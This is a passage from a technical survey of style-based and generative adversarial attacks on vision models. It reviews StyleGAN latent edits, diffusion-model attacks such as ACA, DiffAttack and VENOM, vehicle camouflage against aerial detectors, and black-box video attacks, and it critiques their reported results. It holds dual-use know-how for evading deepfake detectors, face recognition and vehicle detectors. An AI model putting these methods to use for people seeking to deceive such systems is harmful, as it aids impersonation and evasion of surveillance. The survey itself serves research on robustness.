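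That drawing network starts from a fixed 4 by 4 grid of learned features and has 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4 by 4 up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. For each layer, a learned formula turns $w$ into two numbers per channel, a scale and an offset. AdaIN then sets the channel's standard deviation to the scale and its mean to the offset, so these statistics come from the code instead of a style image. Each AdaIN step erases the channel's previous mean and standard deviation, so each pair of numbers governs only one layer's output.

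StyleGAN also adds a new grid of random noise at each layer to vary details such as the position of individual hairs. Karras and colleagues showed what the styles and noise control by copying some layers' styles from one generated face to another, and by changing only the noise.

| Input | What it changes in a face |
|---|---|
| Styles at 4 to 8 pixels | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses |
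| Styles at 16 to 32 pixels | Smaller facial features, hair style, open or closed eyes |
| Styles at 64 to 1024 pixels | Colour scheme and fine surface structure |
| Noise | Placement of hairs, stubble, freckles and pores |

"Style" here includes pose and eyeglasses, which style transfer would count as content. An attack on the fine layers changes colour and surface, but one on the coarse layers can change what the picture shows.

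The generator uses an intermediate code $w$ because the random code $z$ must follow a fixed distribution, which may not match how attributes are distributed in the training photographs. If the photographs include no long-haired men, the generator has to bend the space of $z$ so that no code produces one, and moving in a straight line through that space may then change several attributes at once. The intermediate code $w$ does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

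### Gradient steps on style and noise

Poursaeed and colleagues leave StyleGAN's weights alone and adjust the per-layer styles, written $s$ here, and the noise variables $\eta$. For a victim $F$ with classification error $J$ and a target label $t$, each step is

$$s\leftarrow s-\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(F(g(s,\eta)),t)\big),\qquad \eta\leftarrow \eta-\delta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\eta J(F(g(s,\eta)),t)\big).$$

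The attacker can update the styles, the noise or both, and can restrict the changes to certain layers. An untargeted attack uses the same rule but sets $t$ to the class to which the victim model assigns the lowest probability. This worked better than raising the error on the original label.

These are PGD's steps without the projection back into a pixel budget, so only the size and number of steps limit the change. For untargeted attacks, $\epsilon$ was 0.004, so after seven steps no style variable had moved by more than 0.028. The pixels may still have changed a great deal, and Poursaeed and colleagues report large $L_p$ distances.

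They attacked Inception-v3 classifiers on images in the manner of LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, using ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats. They also attacked a gender classifier on faces in the manner of CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Untargeted attacks usually took 2 to 10 steps and targeted ones 3 to 15. Over 1,000 random images, the averages were:

| Variables changed | LSUN, untargeted | LSUN, targeted | Faces |
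|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 6.8 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

The counts are a poor measure of which input is more vulnerable. They make attacking through noise seem easier, but a noise step is 25 to 50 times larger than a style step and acts on different variables.

The classifiers had 0% accuracy on the finished images for both LSUN and the faces. The attack runs until the classifier makes a mistake, so this figure mainly shows that the search rarely fails. Human judgments of the images are a more informative test, because changing the styles sometimes altered the pose or even added and removed objects.

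Poursaeed and colleagues showed online workers 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based LSUN images. Three workers judged each image, and the majority gave the original label to 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. In a second test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. If each image counts as one independent verdict, the drop for style is about three standard errors, so it is probably genuine but small. The test also included 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how workers rated them. The results therefore support the claim that the attack adds few visible flaws to StyleGAN's own, but not their description of the images as indistinguishable from natural ones.

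### What a certificate covers

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried the images on a certified defence, randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had applied to ImageNet. The defended classifier labels many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and outputs the most common label. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies receive that label and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change with an $L_2$ norm below

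$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound.) With $\sigma=0.5$, the setting in this test, and $p=0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. The flat blue cast on the photograph of a bus had an $L_2$ norm of about 26, more than twenty times as large.

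The certificate for a photograph of a car covers only images almost identical to it, and a StyleGAN image of a car is far too different to be covered. The method can also certify the StyleGAN image, but that certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of an adversarial car image "cat", the defence guarantees that the label will stay "cat" under small changes to the image.

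The smoothed ResNet-50 classified 63.1% of clean images correctly, but only 37.8% of 400 noise-based images and 21.7% of 400 style-based ones. Poursaeed and colleagues seem to have made the attack images against an ordinary Inception-v3 network, so an attacker who targeted the defended model directly would probably fool it more often. They do not say whether the clean images came from StyleGAN. If the clean images were photographs, part of the drop may have occurred because generated images are harder for this classifier even without an attack.

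Poursaeed and colleagues say that their attack breaks the defence, but as with Song and colleagues' digits, no certificate turned out to be false.

### Training on the generated images

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues followed up with *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), in which they trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean images and adversarial images made with StyleGAN. They changed pairs of neighbouring StyleGAN layers separately, so that the training images included coarse, medium and fine changes. They used only adversarial images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches produce less realistic pictures.

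Adversarial training on pixel noise usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Training on the style-code attacks raised it slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN and from 95.7% to 96.2% on the faces. To test images from a different dataset, Poursaeed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell LSUN's cars from its cats and then showed it cars and cats from ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0%, about the same gain as on LSUN's own test images (94.2% to 94.7%). These gains are all about half a point, and the paper gives no error bars, so it is safer to conclude only that this training doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

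The effect on robustness was much larger. The table gives accuracy on LSUN for classifiers trained on different attacks. The spatial attack warps the image slightly, and the perceptual attack limits changes using a learned measure of visual similarity instead of pixel distance.

| Trained on | Clean | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Recolouring | Spatial | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 52.3% | 47.8% | 28.9% |
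| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 37.9% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 60.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 42.5% | 46.3% | 30.1% |

Training on feature-space images barely helped Xu and colleagues' classifier against PGD, but training on StyleGAN images helps against every attack here, plausibly because of the variety of changes in those images. Each of the other kinds of training still defends better against its own attack than StyleGAN training does.

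Poursaeed and colleagues report an average accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for their StyleGAN training and 36.5% for perceptual training, but each average leaves out a different attack. On the three attacks that neither method trained on (PGD, recolouring and spatial), the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%. StyleGAN training has a clearer advantage on clean images, where its accuracy is 17 points higher.

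The 78.4% result against the StyleGAN attack itself calls for more caution, because Poursaeed and colleagues do not say whether they made new test images against the retrained classifier or reused images made against the old one. Reused images would be an easier test.

### One shared vector for many fake faces

Other attacks target detectors of synthetic images, which decide whether a picture came from a camera or a generator. The usual definition of an adversarial example requires that people still see the right answer, but people often cannot tell where a picture came from, so the definition fits these attacks only loosely.

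Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 detector that had learned from images made by an older GAN and also recognised fakes from ten other generators. Instead of searching anew for each face, they looked for one vector $\tilde w$ that would make many StyleGAN faces pass as real. At each step they drew a random code $z$, generated a face from $z$ and the current $\tilde w$, and moved $\tilde w$ in the direction that made the detector more likely to be wrong. If $f$ is the detector's score for "fake", the search in effect solves

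$$\min_{\tilde w}\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(g(z,\tilde w))\big].$$

In this attack, $z$ sets high-level attributes such as pose and hair, and $\tilde w$ sets low-level ones such as freckles. This differs from StyleGAN's notation, in which the mapping network computes $w$ from $z$. If all the faces shared a full intermediate code, they would be nearly identical, so $\tilde w$ must stand for only part of the input, probably the fine styles or the noise.

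The shared vector cut the detector's AUC from 0.99 to 0.17. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real photograph. Random guessing gives 0.5, and at 0.17 the detector usually scores the real photograph higher. The AUC also limits the detection rate, which is the share of fakes caught at a given threshold. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, an AUC of 0.99 implies a detection rate of at least 80%, and an AUC of 0.17 implies one of at most 18%. These limits hold because loosening the threshold never reduces the number of fakes caught.

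The attack was white-box, and Carlini and Farid judged the faces photorealistic by eye, without a study of raters. They also point out that someone who wants a fake profile picture doesn't need a particular face. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, such a person could upload ordinary generated faces until one passed, which would take ten attempts on average.

Searching separately for each face is even more effective. In *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) took gradient steps on StyleGAN's random code, its noise inputs or both. The accuracy of two detectors fell from 97% and 93% to 0%, and most faces evaded detection after one or two steps. Changing the noise at a single level worked almost perfectly at the three finest levels and hardly at all at the three coarsest, which suggests that these detectors rely on fine texture. Taking too many steps,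 or steps that were too large, visibly distorted the faces.

*AVA* (2023) applies the idea to commercial detectors. It describes changes to eleven facial attributes, including hair colour, lipstick and earrings, and argues that pixel distances are not a fair measure of such edits.

### Starting from a real photograph

An attacker who wants to alter a particular photograph must first find a latent code that reproduces it. This is called inversion. As Xia and colleagues define it, the task is to solve

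$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\ell\big(G(z),x\big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $G$ the generator and $\ell$ a measure of the difference between two images. An attacker can solve this by gradient descent, which is accurate but slow, or train an encoder network to guess the code at once, which is fast but may lose details or even a person's identity. Hybrid methods start from the encoder's guess and refine it.

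The attacker wants a code that reproduces the photograph accurately and can also be edited. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) argues that an inversion method should be judged on both reconstruction and editability, and *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) describes a trade-off between them. Codes from StyleGAN's usual latent spaces are easy to edit, but those spaces are too narrow to reproduce every photograph accurately.

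The generator's training data sets a harder limit. A StyleGAN trained on faces has no code for a stop sign, and forcing an unfamiliar image into its latent space may give a code that can no longer be edited in meaningful ways. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists the same weaknesses in Latent-HSJA, which uses StyleGAN2 to attack models that cannot be inspected: inversion errors, too few dimensions to search, and a need for domain-specific generators. Later versions of StyleGAN for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have loosened the domain limit somewhat.

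Within a single domain, recent inversion methods are good enough for a strong attack. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attacks face-recognition systems, which compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. It inverts one photograph with a hybrid method, then fine-tunes the generator to reproduce that photograph more closely. It then searches for a change $\delta$ to the latent code, with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\beta$, that minimises the similarity the victim model measures between the edited face and the second photograph. The resulting edits were mainly ageing and changes in pose and lighting.

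A ResNet system recognised 99.1% of 216 matching pairs from the standard Labeled Faces in the Wild collection. Under attack, this fell to 70.8% with $\beta=2$ and 39.5% with $\beta=3$. Filters such as JPEG compression restored at most 6 percentage points, as expected if the attack does not depend on fine noise. Training on a fast version of the attack raised accuracy to 84.3% at $\beta=2$ and 50.7% at $\beta=3$. On a second collection, VGG-Face, the same training raised accuracy from 59.6% to 65.4% at $\beta=2$, but only from 34.6% to 35.3% at $\beta=3$. Training took four days on eight graphics cards, after about nine days on one card to invert the training photographs and fine-tune the generator.

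### Edits that change the right answer

Shapira and colleagues found that people also became much worse at matching the faces at $\beta=3$. Some of those edits had therefore changed the apparent identity, and a model that rejects such a match is not clearly wrong. The results at $\beta=2$ are better evidence of a weakness in the model.

The gender classifier raises the same problem. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that their attack removed some men's beards and made some women's faces more masculine, which could lead a person to change the label too. Their user study covered only LSUN images, so it doesn't show how many of the altered faces people would still label the same way.

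A GAN's training does not stop an attack from changing an image's true label. The discriminator penalises unrealistic images, but it also accepts a realistic face of a different person, or a realistic 7 where the attacker wanted a 1. Song and colleagues added an auxiliary classifier to preserve the label, but human readers still did not recognise about half of their 1s as 1s. The StyleGAN attacks rely on taking few or small steps, and how large a change is acceptable depends on the label. Changing a person's hair colour mostly preserves their identity, but it changes the correct answer for a hair-colour classifier.

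## Style editing with diffusion models

A GAN can generate only the kinds of picture in its training data. Diffusion models trained on large collections of captioned images cover far more subjects, so an attacker can start from almost any photograph. Some attacks use such a model to change a picture's colours, textures or shapes. Others use similar methods to make an adversarial change harder to see.

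### Latent diffusion and two ways in

Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent code $z_0$, and its decoder turns such a code back into a picture. Training mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into the code:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so the last codes are almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy code, the step number and a text prompt. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean code:

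$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Suppose one entry of the clean code is 2, the noise is 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The noisy entry is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the network predicts 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate of the clean entry is 1.925, close to the true value of 2. At the noisiest step, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.0047, the same error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 1.45. The model therefore starts from noise and removes it over many steps instead of all at once.

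DDIM, the usual sampling method, adds no new randomness during denoising, so it can also run backwards. Running it backwards on a photograph, which is the diffusion version of inversion, gives a noisy code from which the model can roughly reproduce the photograph. An attacker can change this code before the model denoises it. Early denoising steps settle the layout and later steps settle the fine detail, so an attacker who inverts further can change more of the picture.

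The attacker can also push every denoising step towards a mistake. If $x_{t-1}$ is the picture decoded after a step, $f$ the victim model and $y_a$ the target label, the push is

$$z_{t-1}\leftarrow z_{t-1}+s\,\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ sets its strength. *AdvDiff* (2023), an early attack of this kind, argues that such guidance produces good images more reliably than running PGD on pictures the model has already finished.

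### ACA, DiffAttack and Diff-PGD

Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) changes the latent code obtained by inverting an image. In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) objected that ColorFool and Natural Color Fool (NCF) fix in advance what may change. They wanted a search that could alter shape, texture and colour together.

They first had to make the inversion more accurate. Stable Diffusion exaggerates the influence of the prompt by predicting the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then taking 7.5 times the first prediction minus 6.5 times the second. An error of 0.02 in the first therefore becomes 0.15, and such errors add up over the steps. ACA gets a prompt from an automatic captioning model. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the empty prompt, separately at each step, until denoising leads back to the original photograph.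 After that it searches for a change $\delta$ to the noisy code $z_T$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(F(x'),y)-0.1\,\text{MSE}(x',x)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\kappa.$$

Here $x'$ is the picture denoised from $z_T+\delta$, $J$ is the classifier's error on the true label $y$, and MSE is the mean squared difference from the original $x$. The limit $\kappa$ applies to the latent code, not to the pixels.

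Computing the exact gradient through every denoising step needs too much memory, so Chen, Li and colleagues replace the derivative of the whole process with a constant, $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 14.58 at the noisiest step. The constant's value doesn't matter, because the attack rescales the gradient and then uses only its sign. In effect, the search treats each number in the noisy code as if it controlled only the matching number in the clean one, a crude approximation that works in practice. When Jiang and colleagues made ACA images using ResNet-50, nine other classifiers misclassified 59.5% of them on average, compared with 41.9% for NCF and about 7% of unaltered photographs.

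ACA changes content as well as style, and the attacker cannot choose the style. Jiang and colleagues found that it disrupted the structure of the original pictures. Its images scored 0.61 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.83 for NCF.

DiffAttack, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, also changes the inverted code, but it tries to leave the picture looking the same. It inverts only 5 of 20 steps, so the layout stays mostly fixed. The loss has three parts:

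- an attack term, which raises the surrogate model's error
- a structure term, which keeps the diffusion model's self-attention maps (records of how parts of the picture relate to each other) close to those of an untouched copy
- a transfer term, which spreads the diffusion model's attention to the object's name evenly over the picture

The transfer term is based on the idea that a diffusion model also recognises objects, so an image that disrupts its recognition should disrupt other models' recognition too. It contributed little in the published test with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, lowering the other classifiers' average accuracy from 66.5% to 65.4%. The shallow inversion mattered much more for appearance. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured this with FID, the distance between two collections of images in a network's feature space, where lower is better. Inverting 10 steps without any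 structure controls gave 97.9, inverting 5 steps gave 66.7, and the full method gave 62.3, compared with 57.8 for unaltered photographs.

DiffAttack images made using ResNet-50 reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 39.2%, compared with 57.8% for NCF. DiffAttack's changes are smoother and more closely tied to objects than ordinary adversarial noise, but they do not give the pictures a new style.

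Diff-PGD is even closer to ordinary noise. Jiang and colleagues describe its basic form as adding norm-bounded noise to the pixels and then redrawing the image with a diffusion model, which makes the noise look more natural. The original paper, *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), also presents regional, customised and physical versions. The customised version can follow a reference style, as AdvCam does, so "Diff-PGD" can refer to a hidden-noise attack or a style attack.

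The distinction seems to matter against adversarially trained models. Jiang and colleagues used a version of basic Diff-PGD with momentum, which smooths the gradient from one step to the next. They made images with ViT-B, a vision transformer, and tested them on ordinary classifiers and an adversarially trained transformer. The figures are error rates.

| Attack | Ordinary classifiers | Adversarially trained transformer |
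|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Diff-PGD | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| NCF | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Diff-PGD beats both colour attacks on ordinary classifiers but does much worse than either on the adversarially trained one. One defended model is weak evidence, but this is the pattern to expect if the redrawn noise still resembles the noise used in training.

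### Later attacks and less visible changes

Most later attacks are designed to fool more models while changing the picture less. Jiang and colleagues call their version adversary preferences alignment (APA), by analogy with training an image generator to match people's preferences. The attacker wants the picture to resemble the original and classifiers to get it wrong. These two preferences conflict, and optimizing for both at once tends to sacrifice one.

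APA therefore deals with them in turn. It first trains a small add-on to the diffusion model's weights, called a LoRA, to reproduce the one photograph under attack. With this add-on, a change to the noisy code disturbs the picture less. APA then attacks in both of the places described above, by searching the inverted code and guiding the last ten denoising steps. It averages the gradient over pictures from intermediate steps to avoid relying too much on the surrogate model's peculiarities.

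With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA fooled the other nine classifiers 75.3% of the time using ACA's approximate gradient and 88.0% using the exact one. On the adversarially trained transformer, however, the exact-gradient version succeeded only 42.1% of the time, less often than ACA. APA's images were closer to the originals than ACA's, at 0.23 compared with 0.37 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. A version that adjusts the prompt instead of the latent code reduced the distance to 0.09 and the success rate to 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues describe APA as keeping structure and colour and making subtle adjustments, mainly in the background, which makes it an unrestricted attack but hardly a style attack.

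VENOM uses guidance and can create an image from a text prompt alone. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that constant guidance often ruins the image, so they turn it off once the image fools the victim model and turn it back on if further denoising undoes the effect. This switching alone improved FID from 36.1 to 15.1. They also average the guidance over successive steps, which recovers some of the attack strength lost by switching.

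VENOM's generated images fooled ResNet-50, the model it targeted, 99.2% of the time, and three other classifiers 35% to 51% of the time. The second range overstates the attack's effect, because ResNet-50 misclassified 28% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from the same labels without any attack. Some rival methods fooled the other classifiers more often, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half the images from two of those methods invalid, with distorted or wrong content, which inflates their success rates. When VENOM starts from a real photograph, the result is almost identical to the original.

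*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem that led ACA to approximate its gradient. It keeps two copies of the latent code and updates each with noise predicted from the other. This makes every update exactly reversible, so the method can recompute earlier codes when it needs them instead of storing them all. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. IDATA also splits the code into coarse and fine components and changes only the coarse one, while its loss penalises visible differences from the original.

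With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA's average success rate on other models was 62.7%, slightly above DiffAttack's 60.9% and ACA's 60.5%. Its advantage was larger against filters meant to clean the image, which reduced its success by 6.2 points on average, compared with 18.1 for DiffAttack. In Pan and colleagues' own test, restricting changes to the coarse component made them less visible but lowered average success from 67.1% to 64.4%, which contradicts their claim that the restriction helps images transfer between models.

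*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising and searches only the latent code between Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. This produces smooth, low-frequency noise, with a soft limit on pixel change. It is not a style attack either. *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, retraining the diffusion model's weights for each photograph.

### Vehicles in the style of their surroundings

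Fang and colleagues also retrain part of the generator, but only once for a whole collection of photographs, and they change the style deliberately. They repaint vehicles in the photographs to match the scene, so that an object detector, which outputs boxes with confidence scores, misses them. The attacker knows the vehicle's outline and may change only the vehicle.

The image-level version takes the new style from a band of pixels around the vehicle. A moving vehicle would need constant repainting to match its surroundings, so the scene-level version takes the style from an object common in that type of scene. Fang and colleagues used multimodal models, which handle both text and images, to sort aerial photographs into five scene types and list the objects in them. They then chose one object for each type, such as a house for residential areas or grass for highways. Stable Diffusion drew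 an example of each object, and a segmentation model cut it out to serve as the style reference.

The restyling network is a ControlNet, an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion follow image inputs as well as text. It receives the vehicle's lightness channel, its outline and the style reference, plus the background in the image-level version. In the first training stage it learns to restyle vehicles without any detector:

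$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathcal{L}_{struct}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_s+\beta\mathcal{L}_b.$$

The structure loss $\mathcal{L}_{struct}$ is the squared difference between the old and new lightness over the vehicle's pixels. As in cAdv, keeping the lightness preserves edges and shapes. The background loss $\mathcal{L}_b$, used only in the image-level version, asks the network to reproduce the surroundings, which helps it to harmonise the vehicle with them. The style loss compares average features over the vehicle with average features over the reference:

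$$\mathcal{L}_s=\sum_l\Big\lVert \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{vehicle}}\phi_l-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{reference}}\phi_l\Big\rVert_1,$$

where $\phi_l$ stands for the channels at layer $l$ of a classifier that reads latent codes. This is a looser description of style than AdaIN or the Gram matrix, because it uses only each channel's mean. Under this loss the toy channel (1, 2, 3, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 2, 2).

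The second stage adds the attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\mathcal{L}_1+\gamma\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{adv}.$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is computed with the restyled vehicle placed back in the real photograph, and it falls as the detector becomes more confident that the vehicle is background. During this stage the network tended to shift the vehicle's colour while the style loss hardly changed. The colour loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ prevents this by comparing the two colour channels of the network's output with those from a frozen copy of the first-stage network.

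Training in a single stage worked less well. Early in training, the network often draws something arbitrary where the vehicle should be. The detector correctly finds no vehicle there, but the adversarial loss still rewards the network. Training the network to draw vehicles first prevents this.

### Results on known detectors

The tests used 728 aerial images from the LINZ collection, taken over Selwyn, New Zealand, and 400 ordinary photographs from COCO. Performance is measured by average precision, which combines how many of the vehicles the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box counts as right if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The table gives the image-level results. "Restyled only" is the same network after the first stage, before it has trained against any detector.

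| Images and detector | Unaltered | AdvCam | Diff-PGD | Restyled only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 90.5 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
| Aerial, ViTDet | 97.8 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 85.2 | 13.7 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 19.2 |

The scene-level version did about as well, with scores from 11.1 to 27.5. The full method takes 7 or 8 seconds per image, compared with about 22 for AdvCam and over 30 for Diff-PGD, both of which run a new search for each image. But it first needs 22,000 to 35,000 training steps for each combination of detector, image collection and version.

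The large lead over AdvCam is hard to interpret because Duan and colleagues built AdvCam to fool classifiers, and a competing team adapted it for this comparison. That team replaced its adversarial loss with one for detectors and ran 1,000 search steps per image. AdvCam scores within about three points of restyling alone, which involves no attack on the detector, except in the scene-level test on aerial images with ViTDet. There, restyling alone did much better, at 52.9 compared with 80.8 for AdvCam. These figures are a little less certain because the table of restyling results prints the full method's scores under the wrong dataset names. The adapted AdvCam seems to have gained little or nothing from its adversarial loss. That could be a real weakness of AdvCam against detectors or a sign that the adaptation was poor, and a version tuned by its own designers might do better.

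Restyling an object, such as painting a car like a house, makes it harder to detect even without adversarial optimisation, but the share of the total fall in detection performance due to style varies. Restyling accounts for about a quarter of the fall on COCO with Faster R-CNN in the image-level test, 7% on aerial images, and about half in the scene-level test with ViTDet.

Fang and colleagues also adapted DiffAttack to detectors, but it reduced Faster R-CNN's score on aerial images only from 98.3 to 98.0. A noise attack with a very large budget of 100/255 reduced the score to 83.5. Hidden changes that transfer well between classifiers may have little effect on a detector, though the doubt about adapted baselines applies here too.

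Simple filters only partly undo the camouflage. Faster R-CNN scored 15.0 on the image-level COCO pictures without filtering, 29.8 after denoising, and 21.4 after smoothing.

### Unseen models and new backgrounds

Camouflage trained against one detector also worked on others. When vehicles were camouflaged to evade Faster R-CNN, scores on aerial images, averaged over the two versions, fell to 33.7 for ViTDet, from 97.4 to 32.3 for YOLOv5 and from 95.4 to 19.3 for YOLOv8. On COCO, the three scores fell to between 30.2 and 40.0. Multimodal models' accuracy at recognizing whether a picture contained a vehicle fell from 96.3% to 10.7% on the aerial images and from 87.5% to 31.8% on COCO.

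In the aerial images, one pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, so a car is only about 35 pixels long. If the car takes on the look of a field, a person might overlook it too, and the image would then be good camouflage but not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The full method preserves structure well by automatic measures, with a structural similarity of 0.97 on aerial images, but Fang and colleagues did not report testing whether people could find the vehicles unaided.

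The scene-level version was also tested in new places by pasting two vehicles of each COCO scene type into five other backgrounds and varying the weather and season. Faster R-CNN scored 99.5 on the clean vehicles and 38.2 on the camouflaged ones. The camouflage still works outside its original photograph, though less well.

### What people compared

In the human study, participants saw a style reference, a vehicle marked with a box, and three edited versions, and chose the version that best matched the reference. With image-level styles, they chose the full method 53.1% of the time, Diff-PGD 36.5% and AdvCam 10.4%. With scene-level styles, the shares were 85.3%, 11.7% and 3.0%. On aerial images with image-level styles, the full method and Diff-PGD were about equal.

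Fang and colleagues present these results as evidence of stealth, but the question was about matching a reference, not realism. A car that matches a lawn perfectly may still look out of place on the road. The comparison also favoured their method, because AdvCam and Diff-PGD could accept only a square patch as their reference.

A second study asked people which vehicle looked most natural in the scene. They chose the full method's vehicle 71.4% of the time on aerial images and 94.6% on COCO, but the alternatives were versions of the same method that each lacked a loss or the two-stage training. Fang and colleagues left out rival methods because those differ in structure as well as style, which would confuse the comparison. That is a fair reason, but the study doesn't show whether people find these vehicles more natural than AdvCam's or would mistake them for unaltered ones.

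### The projector test

Fang and colleagues tested the camouflage physically by projecting images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographing them with a phone. Projecting the unaltered images hardly changed the detector's confidence. When they projected the camouflaged images, Faster R-CNN missed all 15 test vehicles, nine from the aerial images and six from COCO.

With 15 successes out of 15, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 78% to 100%. The result also depends on the confidence threshold for counting a vehicle as detected, which was 0.948 for aerial images and 0.806 for COCO. These thresholds gave the best balance of missed vehicles and false alarms on other images. Some camouflaged vehicles may have scored fairly high, since the reported upper limits were 0.55 for scene-level aerial images and 0.71 for image-level COCO images. A system with a threshold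 of 0.5 might have detected a few of them.

Using a projector also avoids much of the difficulty of physical attacks. The phone stood close to the projector, so it captured the pattern from almost the intended angle. A painted pattern has to work from all sides and in daylight, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint.

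## Style attacks on models that cannot be inspected

Fang and colleagues trained their camouflage with full access to a detector. Commercial services don't offer that access, and a user who uploads a file gets back only a label, sometimes with a confidence score. An attacker can still query the service by sending it many slightly different versions of an image and learning from the answers. Alternatively, the attacker can build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on transferability, the tendency of images that fool one model to fool others.

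### StyleFool: restyle the clip, then query

*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) attacks video classifiers, which name the action in a short clip, such as archery or a haircut. The attacker sees only the top label and its confidence score, and may send at most 300,000 queries per clip.

The attacker first chooses a style image from a large set of video frames. To avoid a painted look, its colours should be close to the clip's. The attacker reduces the clip's first frame and each candidate to three representative colours, places these as points $\phi$ in a cone-shaped version of HSV space, and picks

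$$s^*=\arg\min_s\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert\phi_i^{x}-\phi_j^{s}\rVert_2,$$

where $x$ is the clip and $s$ a candidate. This sum does not quite reward a matching palette. Suppose colours were points on a line and the clip's were 0, 5 and 10. A style image with the same three colours would score 40, but one with all three colours at 5 would score 30 and win.

For a targeted attack, the attacker takes the style image from the target class and adds a penalty of $10{,}000\,(1-p)$ to the sum of the nine colour distances. Here $p$ is the victim model's confidence in the target label when the attacker submits the image as a motionless clip. The distances add up to at most 900, so colour affects the choice only between images whose confidence differs by less than 0.09.

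The second stage restyles every frame using content, Gram-matrix and smoothness losses, much as AdvCam does for a single image. Frames restyled separately tend to flicker, so another loss compares each frame with the previous one after shifting its pixels to follow the motion.

The third stage adds noise. The attacker cannot compute the gradient of the loss $L$, so they estimate it by testing random patterns $\delta_i$ and their opposites:

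$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\delta_i\big[L(x+\sigma\delta_i)-L(x-\sigma\delta_i)\big].$$

The estimate uses $n = 64$ test clips, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the patterns. A pattern gets more weight in the estimate if adding it and subtracting it have very different effects. The finished clip must stay within 0.05, about 13/255, of the restyled clip at every pixel. StyleFool therefore adds norm-bounded noise to a style change that has no pixel limit.

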